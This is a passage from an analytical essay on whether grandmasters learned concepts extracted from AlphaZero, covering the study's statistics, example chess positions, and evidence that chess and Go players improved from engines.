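If nothing had changed between the phases, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.4% of the time (a p-value of 0.024). Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small numbers, gives a p-value of 0.04. With one fewer correct answer in Phase 3, it would give 0.06, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the improvement is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 39 percentage points.

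The formula for z assumes that the 104 answers are independent, but they are not, because they come from four people and 13 concepts. A player who understands a concept after Phase 2 may do better on all four of its puzzles in Phase 3, so those four answers provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would.

Schut and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing concepts instead of puzzles. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches the scores above (11 more puzzles solved, over 13 concepts). They give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. The gain would then be about seven standard errors from zero, too large to attribute to chance.

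But the standard error can't be that small. The journal version also reports that scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The most even set of changes that fits these numbers is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three concepts with no change and two losses of one. Its standard error is 0.32, the smallest possible for any set that fits. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, so p is at least 0.02. If the changes were more uneven, the result could miss the 0.05 threshold.

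Other ways of counting give weaker results:

| What the test compares | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles | 13, then 24 solved of 52 | 0.04 |
| All puzzles except Grandmaster 1's | 13, then 19 solved of 40 | 0.25 |
| Concepts | 8 up, 2 down, 3 level | 0.11 |
| Players | 4 up, none down | 0.13 |

The last two rows use the sign test, which considers only whether a score rose or fell, not by how much, so it can easily miss a real effect. With four players, its p-value can't be lower than 0.125, even if all of them go from zero to a perfect score. Leaving out Grandmaster 1 is unfair as a test, since that player had the largest gain, but it shows how much of the evidence comes from one person, who started at zero and could not have done worse.

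The result is more convincing than these figures alone would make it, because the researchers decided at random which of a concept's puzzles went into Phase 1 and which into Phase 3. If the players hadn't changed, and each would have solved the same puzzles in either phase, only the random split would determine how many of the 37 solved puzzles ended up in Phase 3. A gap of 11 or more would then arise about 4% of the time, however similar the puzzles were to each other. The Phase 3 puzzles may well have been easier, since four puzzles per concept is too few for differences in difficulty to average out, but the 4% already includes the chance of an uneven split.

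So the players probably became better at solving these puzzles. This conclusion applies only to these four players and 13 concepts, and the experiment doesn't show why they improved.

### What besides the concepts could have raised the scores?

By Phase 3, unlike in Phase 1, the players had practised on a dozen or more difficult positions, knew what kind of puzzle to expect, and had seen AlphaZero's solutions. Any of these could have helped them with new AlphaZero puzzles, whether or not they had learned a concept.

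The most serious possibility is that the grandmasters learned to guess AlphaZero's style. In a hypothetical example, a player narrows half the puzzles down to two moves, a natural one and a strange one, and AlphaZero's move is always the strange one. In the other half, the player never considers AlphaZero's move. In Phase 1, the player chooses between the two moves by tossing a coin and solves 25% of the puzzles. Phase 2 then shows the player one strange solution after another. If the player now picks the strange move nine times out of ten, the Phase 3 score is 45%, and the gain of 20 percentage points almost exactly matches the four grandmasters' improvement. The player has learned something about AlphaZero, or about how the researchers chose their puzzles, but nothing about any particular concept. The rule against wrong reasons would catch some of these guesses but probably miss many, because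 a grandmaster can find sensible reasons for most moves.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that the teaching may have prompted the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, though they say it is unclear how much. They argue that the effect should be smaller for elite players, who look for hidden ideas all the time. That is reasonable as a point about how hard the players search, but they also have to decide when to trust a hidden idea over a natural move, and 12 solutions that nearly all reject the natural move are useful evidence for that decision.

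#### AlphaZero's move as the only right answer

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. According to the preprint's appendix, the researchers did not remove positions where another move was nearly as good. Their earlier threshold for near-ties compared only two lines, so a position could still have a third move as strong as AlphaZero's.

In such a position, a grandmaster could find an excellent move and get no credit. This would lower the scores in both phases but would not by itself create an improvement. Scores would improve if the players learned from Phase 2 which of several good moves AlphaZero tends to prefer. The split between training runs over the Ruy Lopez suggests that some of these preferences are arbitrary, and learning an arbitrary preference would raise a player's score without making the player stronger.

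Measuring how much each chosen move changes the expected result would help with this. A strong engine could evaluate the position after the player's move and after AlphaZero's, and the difference would be the score. A player who went from losing an average of 0.3 points per puzzle to losing 0.1 would have improved at chess, regardless of how often their move matched AlphaZero's.

#### The control that the network student had

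In the teachability test, Schut and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by training a second student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The human study has no comparable control. No group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, and nobody solved random AlphaZero puzzles before and after the teaching. Even the network trained on random positions improved somewhat on the prototypes, so if people learn in a similar way, at least part of the grandmasters' improvement was not specific to the concepts they were taught.

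Each player could serve as their own control, which would avoid the difficulty of finding a second group of world champions. A player with four concepts could study AlphaZero's solutions for two of them, chosen at random, and then solve new puzzles for all four. Practice, familiarity with the format and a feeling for AlphaZero's style should help equally with all the puzzles, so any additional improvement on the two studied concepts would be evidence that the player had learned them.

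Such an experiment would need many more puzzles. Suppose general learning alone would raise the share solved from 25% to 36%, and learning the concept would raise it further to 46%. By the usual formula, the experiment would need about 375 puzzles in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 36% and 46%. If every player attempted six puzzles of each kind in Phase 3, that would take more than 60 players. The original study had only 52 puzzles in Phase 3, so it would probably have been too small to isolate the effect of the concepts even with a control.

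### Moves that the players considered and rejected

Schut and colleagues report that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but decided against it. These answers were marked the same as those from players who never thought of the move, although judging a move to be worse than another is a different kind of mistake from not thinking of it.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people have strong expectations about which ideas are relevant in a position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, Phase 2 could have taught the players to take a familiar idea seriously in a position where they would normally dismiss it. That would still fit the researchers' broad definition of machine-unique knowledge, but it is hard to distinguish from a general willingness to trust strange moves.

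The players' comments could show how the teaching affected them. If they mentioned AlphaZero's move about equally often in both phases but chose it more often in Phase 3, the teaching mainly affected their judgement. If they mentioned it more often in Phase 3, the teaching changed which moves they thought of. Outsiders can't check this, because Schut and colleagues have withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

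The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions "how much actual learning of the concepts occurred" and suggests that the grandmasters' misses had more to do with calculation than with unknown concepts. It adds that weighing several ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. The players who considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it fit this description well.

The objection is a good explanation of why the players missed so many puzzles, but not of why they missed fewer in Phase 3, since an hour with AlphaZero's solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player calculate better. However, the solutions could have shown the players which lines to calculate. A player who had seen several quiet moves justified by a much later sacrifice might spend more of the ten minutes on lines of that type. This probably counts as learning a concept if it helps only in positions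 that share the concept, but it is closer to a good habit if it helps in any AlphaZero puzzle.

A different task would test knowledge of a concept separately from skill at calculation. The researchers could show each player pairs of new positions, one a prototype of the concept the player had studied and the other a prototype of a different concept, and ask which belongs with the earlier examples. A player could answer correctly without finding the best move, and one who had only learned to prefer strange moves would do no better than chance.

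### From the preprint to the journal version

The two versions report the same scores but describe them differently. In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues write that they "show that these concepts are learnable by top human experts" and call the result an important first milestone. In the main text, they write that the players "improve notably".

In the 2025 abstract, the researchers describe the experiment as a "preliminary human study", acknowledge its small scale and call the result a proof of concept. They write that the improvement suggests the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding". In the main text of the journal version, they likewise write that the results "suggest" the grandmasters learned, and they say a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

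The later version also lists other factors that could have affected the scores. Some puzzles may have been harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players may have overthought their answers. The time limit, set because the players had little time to spare, may have kept them from understanding the ideas more deeply. If so, the study underestimates what grandmasters could learn. The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero in Phase 2, so they could find out why it doesn't play the natural move instead of only seeing the move it does play.

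The journal version's wording isn't consistently more cautious. It still describes the average gain per concept as statistically significant and concludes that people could learn most of the concepts, because scores rose for eight of the 13. With only four puzzles before and four after, a rise for a single concept is weak evidence of learning. Suppose a player has a 35% chance of solving each puzzle and learns nothing. The score will still rise about 36% of the time and fall equally often. Across 13 such concepts, that means about five rises and five falls on average. Eight rises is more than that, but nobody can tell which of the eight reflect learning.

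### What a repetition would need

The supporting information for the journal version includes all the prototypes from the experiment, so outsiders can repeat the part with human players. Repeating the search for concepts with the same program would require access to AlphaZero, which outsiders don't have.

A repeat of the experiment could give the same puzzles to many players, show AlphaZero's lines for a random half of the concepts, and swap the Phase 1 and Phase 3 puzzles for half the players. The swap would cancel out differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles, which the original design left to chance. Giving the same concepts to several people would also show whether some are consistently easier to learn.

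Schut and colleagues chose world-class grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could absorb ideas beyond it. A larger study could recruit ordinary grandmasters, who are far more numerous, but they might miss the puzzles because they lack knowledge that stronger players already have. Their improvement could then come from learning established chess ideas, and the study would answer a slightly different question. Testing players over a wide range of ratings would show whether this happens. If stronger players benefited as much as weaker ones, a lack of ordinary chess knowledge would be a less likely explanation.

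The original experiment also ended with Phase 3, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. A second test a few months later, with new puzzles and no further teaching, would show whether the players had kept what they learned. Showing that the teaching affected their tournament games would be much harder, because a concept that applies to rare positions might come up only once in a hundred games.

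## What the taught ideas look like on the board

Schut and colleagues published several of the puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and some of the grandmasters' remarks. The solutions they discuss in most detail are all quiet moves, which capture nothing and give no check. Their purpose becomes clear only several moves later.

### Leaving an attack to play on the other wing

In the main example in the journal version, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king on f8, which has little protection. Schut and colleagues expect most players to continue the attack with 37.Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays 37.Qc1, retreating the queen to the first rank so that White can regroup its pieces on the queenside, away from Black's king.

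The move relieves the pressure on Black's king, and the regrouping is slow enough for Black to improve the defence. According to the journal version, this is still the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any label oversimplifies it. Strong players already know that switching an attack from one wing to the other can overstretch a defence. It is unusual to switch when White's pieces already seem ideally placed to attack the king.

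### One concept from study to test

Schut and colleagues describe one concept more fully than the others. They say it involves improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. One grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept at first and 2 of 4 in the later test. They show two of the puzzles the player studied and two from that test.

#### Provoking a pawn move with 9.Bg5

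In the first position, Black has knights on d4 and f6, a pawn on e5 and a bishop on g7. White's king is still on e1. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings out the bishop and attacks the knight on d4.

AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which pins the knight on f6 to Black's queen. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, it retreats to e3. White has used two moves to reach e3 instead of one, but Black has used a move to play h6, so neither side has lost time. The position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

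That small difference helps White in two ways. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, play the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn to f5. With the h-pawn on h6, this advance would leave the pawn on g6 without another pawn to protect it. White can also advance a pawn to g5 to attack the pawn on h6 and open lines on the kingside. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and gave both reasons, describing the pawn on h6 as a "hook" for White's g-pawn.

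The pawn on h6 also makes a queen sacrifice possible:

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 0-0 | White provokes the pawn move, and Black castles |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | The players exchange knights |
| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes a pawn. Black's knight leaves f6, so the bishop on g7 now attacks the queen |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 | White takes the knight and lets Black take the queen |
| 14.Bxd4 | White takes the bishop |

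White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points for 6 by the point values taught to beginners. White also took a pawn on move 12, so it is only 2 points behind.

White's compensation is an attack on the king. The capture on g4 has opened the h-file for White's rook, and the bishop on d4 controls the diagonal to h8. White threatens to take the h6 pawn with the rook and then play Rh8, which would be checkmate because the bishop protects the rook. If the pawn were still on h7, Black's king would protect it and the attack would fail. Schut and colleagues judge White to be better with the pawn on h6 and lost without it. The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* also reports that the pawn's position changes which side is better.

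In the line AlphaZero considers best for both sides, Black plays 9...Nxf3+ 10.Qxf3 h6 11.Be3, and White is slightly better after several quiet moves. The sacrifice does not occur in this line, but it helps explain why Black should avoid the other one. Although the sacrifice is the most striking idea in the position, the concept vector may have little to do with it, because Schut and colleagues' method selected prototypes by comparing AlphaZero's preferred line with an inferior one.

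#### Preparing a pawn advance with 21.Qd2

In the second position, White's king is on b1, and White has advanced pawns on the kingside. The grandmaster wanted to continue the advance with 21.g5, which attacks the knight on f6. After 21...Nh5 22.Bxh5 Rxh5, White would bring both rooks to the h-file.

AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2. This stops Black's knight from jumping to e4 and protects the pawn on f4. It also prepares to advance the b-pawn to b4, which gains space but removes the pawn in front of White's king.

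Schut and colleagues illustrate the plan with a long line that begins 21...Rh7 22.h5 Rdh8 23.Rh3 gxh5 24.g5 Ng4 25.Rf1 Nf8. Both of Black's rooks are now on the h-file, far from the queenside. White plays 26.b4, and Black's queen takes the pawn with check. White's king moves to a1, and Black's queen retreats to a5.

White then gives up another pawn with 28.f5 exf5 and moves the queen to b2, on the newly opened b-file. After 29...Ne6, White sacrifices a knight with 30.Nxd5 cxd5. This clears the third rank, so the rook on h3 can cross to a3 and attack Black's queen. The line ends with 31...Qc7 32.Bxa6. Since move 21, White has given up a knight and three pawns for two pawns, but Schut and colleagues judge White's position better because of the attack.

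After seeing AlphaZero's solution, the grandmaster called 21.Qd2 "a useful move" and gave ordinary reasons for it, such as protecting f4. The player called the later advance to b4 "not natural". The journal version combines these remarks, reporting that the player described the idea as "useful" but "not natural", which makes 21.Qd2 sound stranger than the player found it.

As in the first puzzle, AlphaZero's preferred line doesn't contain the sacrifice. Black replies 21...Qc7, and White improves the bishop and rooks. The advance to b4 appears only in alternative lines.

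#### Two new positions that the player solved

In the first of the published test positions, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's 24.Bb3. The move forces Black's rook from e8 to d8, where it must defend a pawn and is less active. White then switches to the other wing. In the example line, 24...Rd8 25.Ba4 Na5 26.Rdh1 brings a white rook to the h-file. If Black errs with 26...Nc4, White plays 27.Bh6 and wins the pawn on f7.

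In the other position, the player had Black and found 22...Bc6. White wants to play f4, but Black can answer 23.f4 with 23...Qb7, so that the queen and bishop both attack White's e4 pawn along the same diagonal. After 24.Nc3 exf4, recapturing with the g-pawn would lose the e4 pawn. White has to play 25.Rxf4 instead, which helps protect e4 but leaves White with a weaker pawn structure.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the player may have learned the concept. The two correct answers are weak evidence of this, because neither requires the player to make a large sacrifice or expose their own king, which was the most unusual part of the earlier examples. Both answers improve a bishop while limiting the opponent's options, which strong players routinely try to do.

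Chance could also explain the improvement. A player with a steady 35% chance of solving each puzzle would go from 0 of 4 to at least 2 of 4 about 8% of the time. Among 13 concepts, that would happen about once on average, and the researchers chose this concept as an example of success.

### A concept that the player did not learn

Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn. It involves giving up material for more space and better-placed pieces.

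In a puzzle from Phase 1, White is a pawn down, but Black's pieces are passive, especially the bishop on b7. AlphaZero plays 33.g4 and slowly advances on the kingside instead of trying to win the pawn back. One line continues 33...g6 34.Qf2 Kh8 35.h4. Black has no active plan, so White can take time over the attack.

The grandmaster found 33.g4 before any teaching but missed some details of the plan. The player had concentrated on making the h-pawn's advance work and had not thought of moving the queen to g2. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the player summed up White's position as "Compensation, zero counterplay".

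In Phase 3, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's 18.a4 but rejected it because of 18...Rc5, with which Black tries to keep the extra material. With 18.a4, White again prioritises gaining space over recovering material, and leaves the king in the centre instead of castling. In AlphaZero's assessment, the rook is badly placed on c5, and White continues 19.a5 Be7 20.a6 to weaken Black's pawns. If Black replies 20...Bf6, White has 21.d4, which attacks the rook and blocks the bishop's diagonal.

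Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably did not learn the concept, and suggest that the concept may be difficult or need more examples. They think people prioritize the same considerations, such as space and king safety, differently.

But this player understood the general idea in Phase 1 and considered the right move in Phase 3, rejecting it because of a particular reply. The player may have stopped calculating too early or misjudged the position after 18...Rc5. This fits the objection in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that the misses had more to do with calculation. So the failure doesn't show that the player couldn't grasp the concept, just as the success on 33.g4 can't be credited to the teaching.

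### Linking new concepts to familiar ones

The examples alone may not show what the positions for one concept have in common. To help interpret the concepts, Schut and colleagues built a graph in which each point is a concept vector and arrows connect the points. Some vectors represent AlphaZero's new concepts, and others represent human-labelled concepts from Stockfish's evaluation terms and the Strategic Test Suite.

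Each arrow has a positive or negative weight, whose size depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The researchers interpret arrows into a new concept as what tends to favour the plan, and arrows out of it as what the plan tends to increase or reduce.

They discuss the two strongest links for each of the two concepts described above:

| AlphaZero's concept | Known concept | Link | Researchers' interpretation |
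|---|---|---|---|
| The concept that includes 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 | Space | Negative in, positive out | The plan gains space, which is easier when there is little to begin with |
| | Recapture | Positive in both directions | The plan may win or recover material later |
| The concept that includes 33.g4 and 18.a4 | Rooks | Positive in | White has active rooks or plans to activate them |
| | King safety | Negative out | White leaves the king less protected than usual |

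These interpretations fit the examples but don't explain much. Many chess plans gain space and involve a recapture, so a player who knew only those two facts could not predict 9.Bg5. Recaptures are also common in ordinary play, and frequent concepts can receive larger weights simply because they occur together with other concepts more often.

The negative link from space may also have a general cause. If White has unusually little space, almost any sensible plan is likely to increase it. To show that the link reflects something particular to this concept, the researchers would have to find that it is weaker or absent for other new concepts.

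In the second case, the graph doesn't clearly support Schut and colleagues' description of the concept as playing with more space despite having less material. The concept's strongest links are to rooks and king safety. Space may still be among the weaker links, since they call the graph "dense", but with so many links it is easy to choose ones that seem to suit the examples.

The journal version presents the graph only as a starting point. It describes the exact similarity between 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 as "perhaps not immediately clear" and the interpretation of such complex concepts as an open problem. Researchers could test the graph by showing players only its links for several concepts and asking them to match each concept to its prototypes. If the players did no better than guessing, the graph would not have helped them understand the concepts.

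### Why AlphaZero chooses different moves

Schut and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences between AlphaZero's choices and the grandmasters', which they describe as conjectures.

#### Different expectations about what matters

Chess teachers often tell beginners to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety in the opening. These rules save time by pointing players to moves that are usually good, but they can also make a player dismiss an exception too quickly. AlphaZero learned without such rules, and Schut and colleagues think this makes it more flexible in deciding which ideas apply to a position.

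"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" points to two habits in AlphaZero's play. AlphaZero places less weight on material than people do and more on space and active pieces, as in the queen sacrifice after 9.Bg5. It also plays across the whole board. In the line after 21.Qd2, for example, it opens the position in front of its own king and moves a rook from one wing to the other.

This explanation fits the puzzles, but the puzzles are a poor sample of AlphaZero's play. The researchers filtered for ideas more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, so the puzzles would tend to show exceptions to human rules even if AlphaZero followed those rules in most positions. Comparing its moves with grandmasters' moves in randomly chosen positions would show how much they usually differ.

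AlphaZero's policy prior also favors some moves before any search, but AlphaZero learned it from self-play instead of from lessons and human games.

#### Playing the opponent as well as the position

In a drawn position, human players may complicate the game in the hope that the opponent makes a mistake, even if this slightly weakens their own position. Schut and colleagues discuss a puzzle of this kind in their appendix. Such traps don't help AlphaZero in self-play, because its opponent has the same knowledge and runs the same search.

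AlphaZero's value estimate predicts the result against an opponent as strong as itself, which may still make mistakes, although the researchers describe AlphaZero as assuming optimal play. The best plan against AlphaZero is not necessarily the best against a person. After 9.Bg5, for instance, a player who sacrifices the queen has to attack accurately with less material. If people often go wrong in such positions, not sacrificing the queen could be the better choice in practice.

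#### Time, fatigue and calculation

Human players tire during long tournament games and have limited time on the clock, so when they are ahead, they often exchange pieces to reduce the risk of a mistake and finish sooner. AlphaZero doesn't tire, and its training doesn't penalize slow wins.

In two more puzzles in the appendix, the grandmaster chose a simpler way to use the advantage than AlphaZero did. In one, the grandmaster simplified a favourable position, while AlphaZero's solution was a slower strategic win. After seeing AlphaZero's solution to the other, the player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

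AlphaZero can also risk complicated positions because it calculates far more than a person can. Schut and colleagues argue that this may lead it to ideas that people can learn even without its computing power. That seems possible for 9.Bg5, where a player can remember that a pawn on h6 makes Black's king more vulnerable. It is less plausible for the line after 21.Qd2, where the advance to b4 depends on several later sacrifices. A player who remembered only that exposing one's own king can be good would probably lose many games.

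The grandmasters may have given some of their wrong answers because they preferred a safer move with a slightly smaller advantage, even though they understood AlphaZero's idea.

### New concepts or new uses of old ones?

The grandmasters found some of AlphaZero's ideas surprising. Their comments include "something new", "very interesting" and "very complicated". These reactions carry some weight because the players have studied chess all their lives and know a vast number of games, so at least some of them would presumably have recognised routine solutions immediately.

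But a player's surprise at a move is weak evidence that the move reflects a new concept. Tactics that use only familiar ideas often surprise players, and the comments are about individual positions rather than what those positions have in common. Schut and colleagues also chose which comments to publish, so we can't tell from the quotations how often the players saw nothing new.

The players' more detailed explanations, however, used ideas that chess players had long before AlphaZero. One grandmaster explained 9.Bg5 by pointing to a weakened pawn structure and a target for White's g-pawn. Comments on 33.g4, possibly from the same player, mentioned compensation and a lack of counterplay. The players could understand much of each solution with concepts they already had, although explaining a move after seeing it is easier than finding it.

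The journal version is largely consistent with this. It says that the elements of the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 are known individually, but that their combination in these positions was new and surprising. This meets the researchers' broad definition of machine-unique knowledge, but none of the published positions clearly requires an idea that players have no words for.

The connection between 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 is unclear. AlphaZero might group them by a property that people have not yet named. The concept vector may instead blend unrelated features, in which case learning to solve one of the positions would do little to help a player with the others.

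To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give grandmasters several sets of four AlphaZero positions, some from a single concept and some chosen at random, and ask for the idea behind each set. Experienced players could probably find a plausible theme in any four strong quiet moves, such as improving a piece before starting an attack, so other grandmasters could test each description by using it to pick out further positions from the same set. If the descriptions worked equally badly for both kinds of set, the concepts might still be too unfamiliar to put into words, but there would be no evidence that people had understood them.

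## How players have learned from game programs by other means

Chess players were learning from AlphaZero years before Schut and colleagues gave its puzzles to grandmasters. They studied its games, looked for recurring patterns and tried them in tournaments. Go players did much the same with AlphaGo and its successors. Nobody extracted concepts from the networks for these players, so their experience gives some idea of how much people can learn without that step.

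### Reading AlphaZero's games by hand

DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish in December 2017 and 200 more a year later. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan had access to many others. According to Google DeepMind (2018), they analysed thousands of games for their book.

In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan (2019) sorted AlphaZero's habits into themes, such as finding secure squares for its pieces, restricting the enemy king, and giving up material for time and space. One chapter covers the rook's pawn, which starts on the a-file or h-file. AlphaZero often advances this pawn until it is close to the opponent's king, where it takes squares away from the king and can later support a checkmate.

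They formed hypotheses about AlphaZero's style and checked them against its games. DeepMind's researchers also ran test games and test positions for them, help that the four grandmasters in the later experiment didn't have. The book gives readers principles in words, illustrated with games.

Most of these principles have a long history. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* points out that the rook's-pawn advance is an old idea, which neural-network engines rate much more highly than earlier engines did. Sadler and Regan also found that much of AlphaZero's play agrees with accepted human wisdom, but some of it breaks established rules.

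Schut and colleagues later described AlphaZero's style in much the same way. But the two descriptions are not independent, because Nenad Tomašev, who reviewed the chess content of *Game Changer*, also helped extract the concepts.

### What Magnus Carlsen took from AlphaZero

Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that he had "become a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), Peter Heine Nielsen traces the program's influence through Carlsen's games that year. Nielsen headed Carlsen's team of analysts, so he knew the preparation behind those games.

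| Opponent and place | Carlsen's move | AlphaZero's idea |
|---|---|---|
| Mamedyarov, Stavanger | 15.h6 | Advance the rook's pawn to cramp the king |
| Aronian, Zagreb | 15.0-0-0 | Value a king's freedom to move |
| Caruana, Douglas | 11.0-0-0 | Value a king's freedom to move |
| So, Stavanger | 10...f4 | A pawn sacrifice from a training game |
| Matlakov, Douglas | 9.h4 | An early pawn advance in a known gambit |

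Carlsen's move against Wesley So is the easiest to trace. Black usually played 10...Nb4 in that position. AlphaZero had found 10...f4 in a training game that DeepMind started from a fixed position one move earlier, and Sadler and Regan analysed it in their book. Carlsen could play the move from memory. He drew the game, a fast tiebreak in which a draw counts as a win for Black.

Against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, Carlsen pushed his h-pawn to h6, a habit of AlphaZero's that applies to more than one position. AlphaZero had made the same push in a test game with a closely related opening, but Carlsen played it four moves earlier in the game. Black's bishop retreated to h8, where it crowded Black's king. Nielsen considered Black strategically lost despite an extra pawn, though Mamedyarov drew.

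The two castling moves are examples of a broader principle that Sadler and Regan noticed. AlphaZero seems to value "king mobility", the number of squares available to a king, more than traditional engines do. Earlier players had always castled kingside in the position Carlsen reached against Levon Aronian. Carlsen castled queenside, which left his king with four available squares and Black's with two. Against Fabiano Caruana, his king had four and Caruana's had one. In both games Carlsen's king had less shelter from pawns, which players normally consider a danger.

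The more general a lesson is, the weaker the evidence that a player learned it from a program. An exact opening move has few possible sources, but a strong player could castle queenside for many reasons. Nielsen writes only that AlphaZero "might approve" of the move against Aronian.

Nielsen also describes a position in which a player apparently missed the idea. Two months before the game in Stavanger, Mamedyarov was playing Black against Carlsen in Shamkir and had a pawn on h4. He could have pushed it to h3, which Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have done. Mamedyarov instead built up pressure along the h-file, and the game was drawn. Nobody mentioned the push in the live commentary or at the press conference. *Game Changer* had been out for about three months, so owning the book, or at least hearing about it, was evidently not enough for leading players to see the move.

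Carlsen's own analyst chose these examples, and they can't show how far the ideas spread. To measure that, someone would have to count how often a rook's pawn reaches the sixth rank in top-level games before and after January 2019, and compare games with the same openings. Even a clear rise might come partly from Leela, which players could run at home from 2018. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues cite work by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta on whether players had adopted AlphaZero's ideas, and describe the questions it raised as "preliminary".

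### Did the best chess players become more accurate?

If neural-network engines taught players to choose better moves, players should make fewer mistakes. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) looked for this improvement in more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year, it covered the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65, along with their opponents.

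Stockfish 16 evaluated every move from the 11th to the 60th. The main measure was accuracy, a score out of 100 for how closely a player's moves match the engine's in quality. The score gives less weight to errors when one side is already winning easily, because losing two pawns' worth of advantage matters much more in an even position.

The top players' accuracy began to rise in the mid to late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet gave them access to strong engines and large collections of games. It levelled off in the early 2010s and fell slightly at the end of the period. The youngest players made their largest gains in the late 1990s. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that neural-network engines have had no significant effect on the best players, "at least, not yet".

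*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a smaller analysis of 2.8 million moves, reported a substantial improvement in the late 2010s. The introduction to *Computers and chess masters* still describes such an improvement, but that paper's results don't support it. The larger analysis deserves more weight, although its data end only a year after Stockfish adopted a neural network. The pandemic also disrupted tournaments in 2020 and 2021, which could have hidden a small gain.

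The study would miss some of the learning that Nielsen describes. Carlsen's 10...f4 falls within the ten opening moves that the researchers left out. His 15.0-0-0 would be included, but a new style isn't necessarily more accurate. Nielsen says it would be bold to claim that castling queenside was better than the usual plan, and he recommends it mainly because it leads to a more complex fight.

Leading players now use engines to find moves of this kind. According to TechSpot, Doggers told Bloomberg that players have given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and are "going for surprises". These surprises lead to positions that the engine rates as equal but the opponent is unlikely to have studied. In one game at the 2024 Candidates, the tournament that selects the world champion's challenger, Hikaru Nakamura chose a theoretically weaker branch of a popular opening because players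 had studied it much less, but he only drew.

Nakamura needed the engine only to check that a strange move was playable. The number of mistakes opponents make after the surprise, and the time they spend on the clock, would be a better measure of how well this works than the player's accuracy, because the player's own moves may be slightly worse than the standard ones.

#### Evidence from the first chess computers

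Bilalić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the top players' accuracy and the strength of the best available engine. Both increased over the same four decades, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) provides better evidence of an effect, from a time when the programs were much weaker. Chess computers reached some players before others, so the researchers could compare players with and without them. West German players, who had access during the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who did not. The computers took the place of human training partners, who were scarce.

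The programs were an imperfect substitute for human opponents because they didn't make typically human mistakes. Someone who trained against one got little practice at dealing with such mistakes, a skill players now depend on when they look for ways to surprise their opponents.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Bilalić and colleagues estimate that commercially available chess engines had reached Carlsen's peak rating by 2006, more than a decade before AlphaZero. In Go, programs were weaker than the best professionals until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and open-source programs of similar design followed within about a year. If superhuman programs improve human play, the effect should therefore be easier to see in Go.

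In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. For example, if those chances were 51% and 54%, the player's move was three percentage points worse. The analysis used 58 billion hypothetical positions, or about 10,000 per move.

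Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more novel moves, ones not seen in earlier games, and these contributed more to the improvement than familiar moves did. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, which improved their decisions.

The timing of Go players' improvement supports a link with the programs. In a study that Bilalić and colleagues summarise, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

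The strongest evidence that the new programs caused players to improve comes from players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to them. Bilalić and colleagues report that these players did not improve significantly, while others who could use the programs did. Military service may also have left less time for training, so the programs might not account for the whole difference. But anything that improved everyone's play at the time, such as a general rise in professional standards, should have helped the soldiers too.

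#### How much did the openings change?

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), the anthropologist Bret Beheim found a smaller effect than the work on novel moves might suggest. Beheim analysed 118,348 go games between people from 1600 to 2024 and grouped them by each player's first move. When mirror images and rotations are counted as the same, players used only 256 pairs of first moves, and eight of those pairs accounted for 90% of the games.

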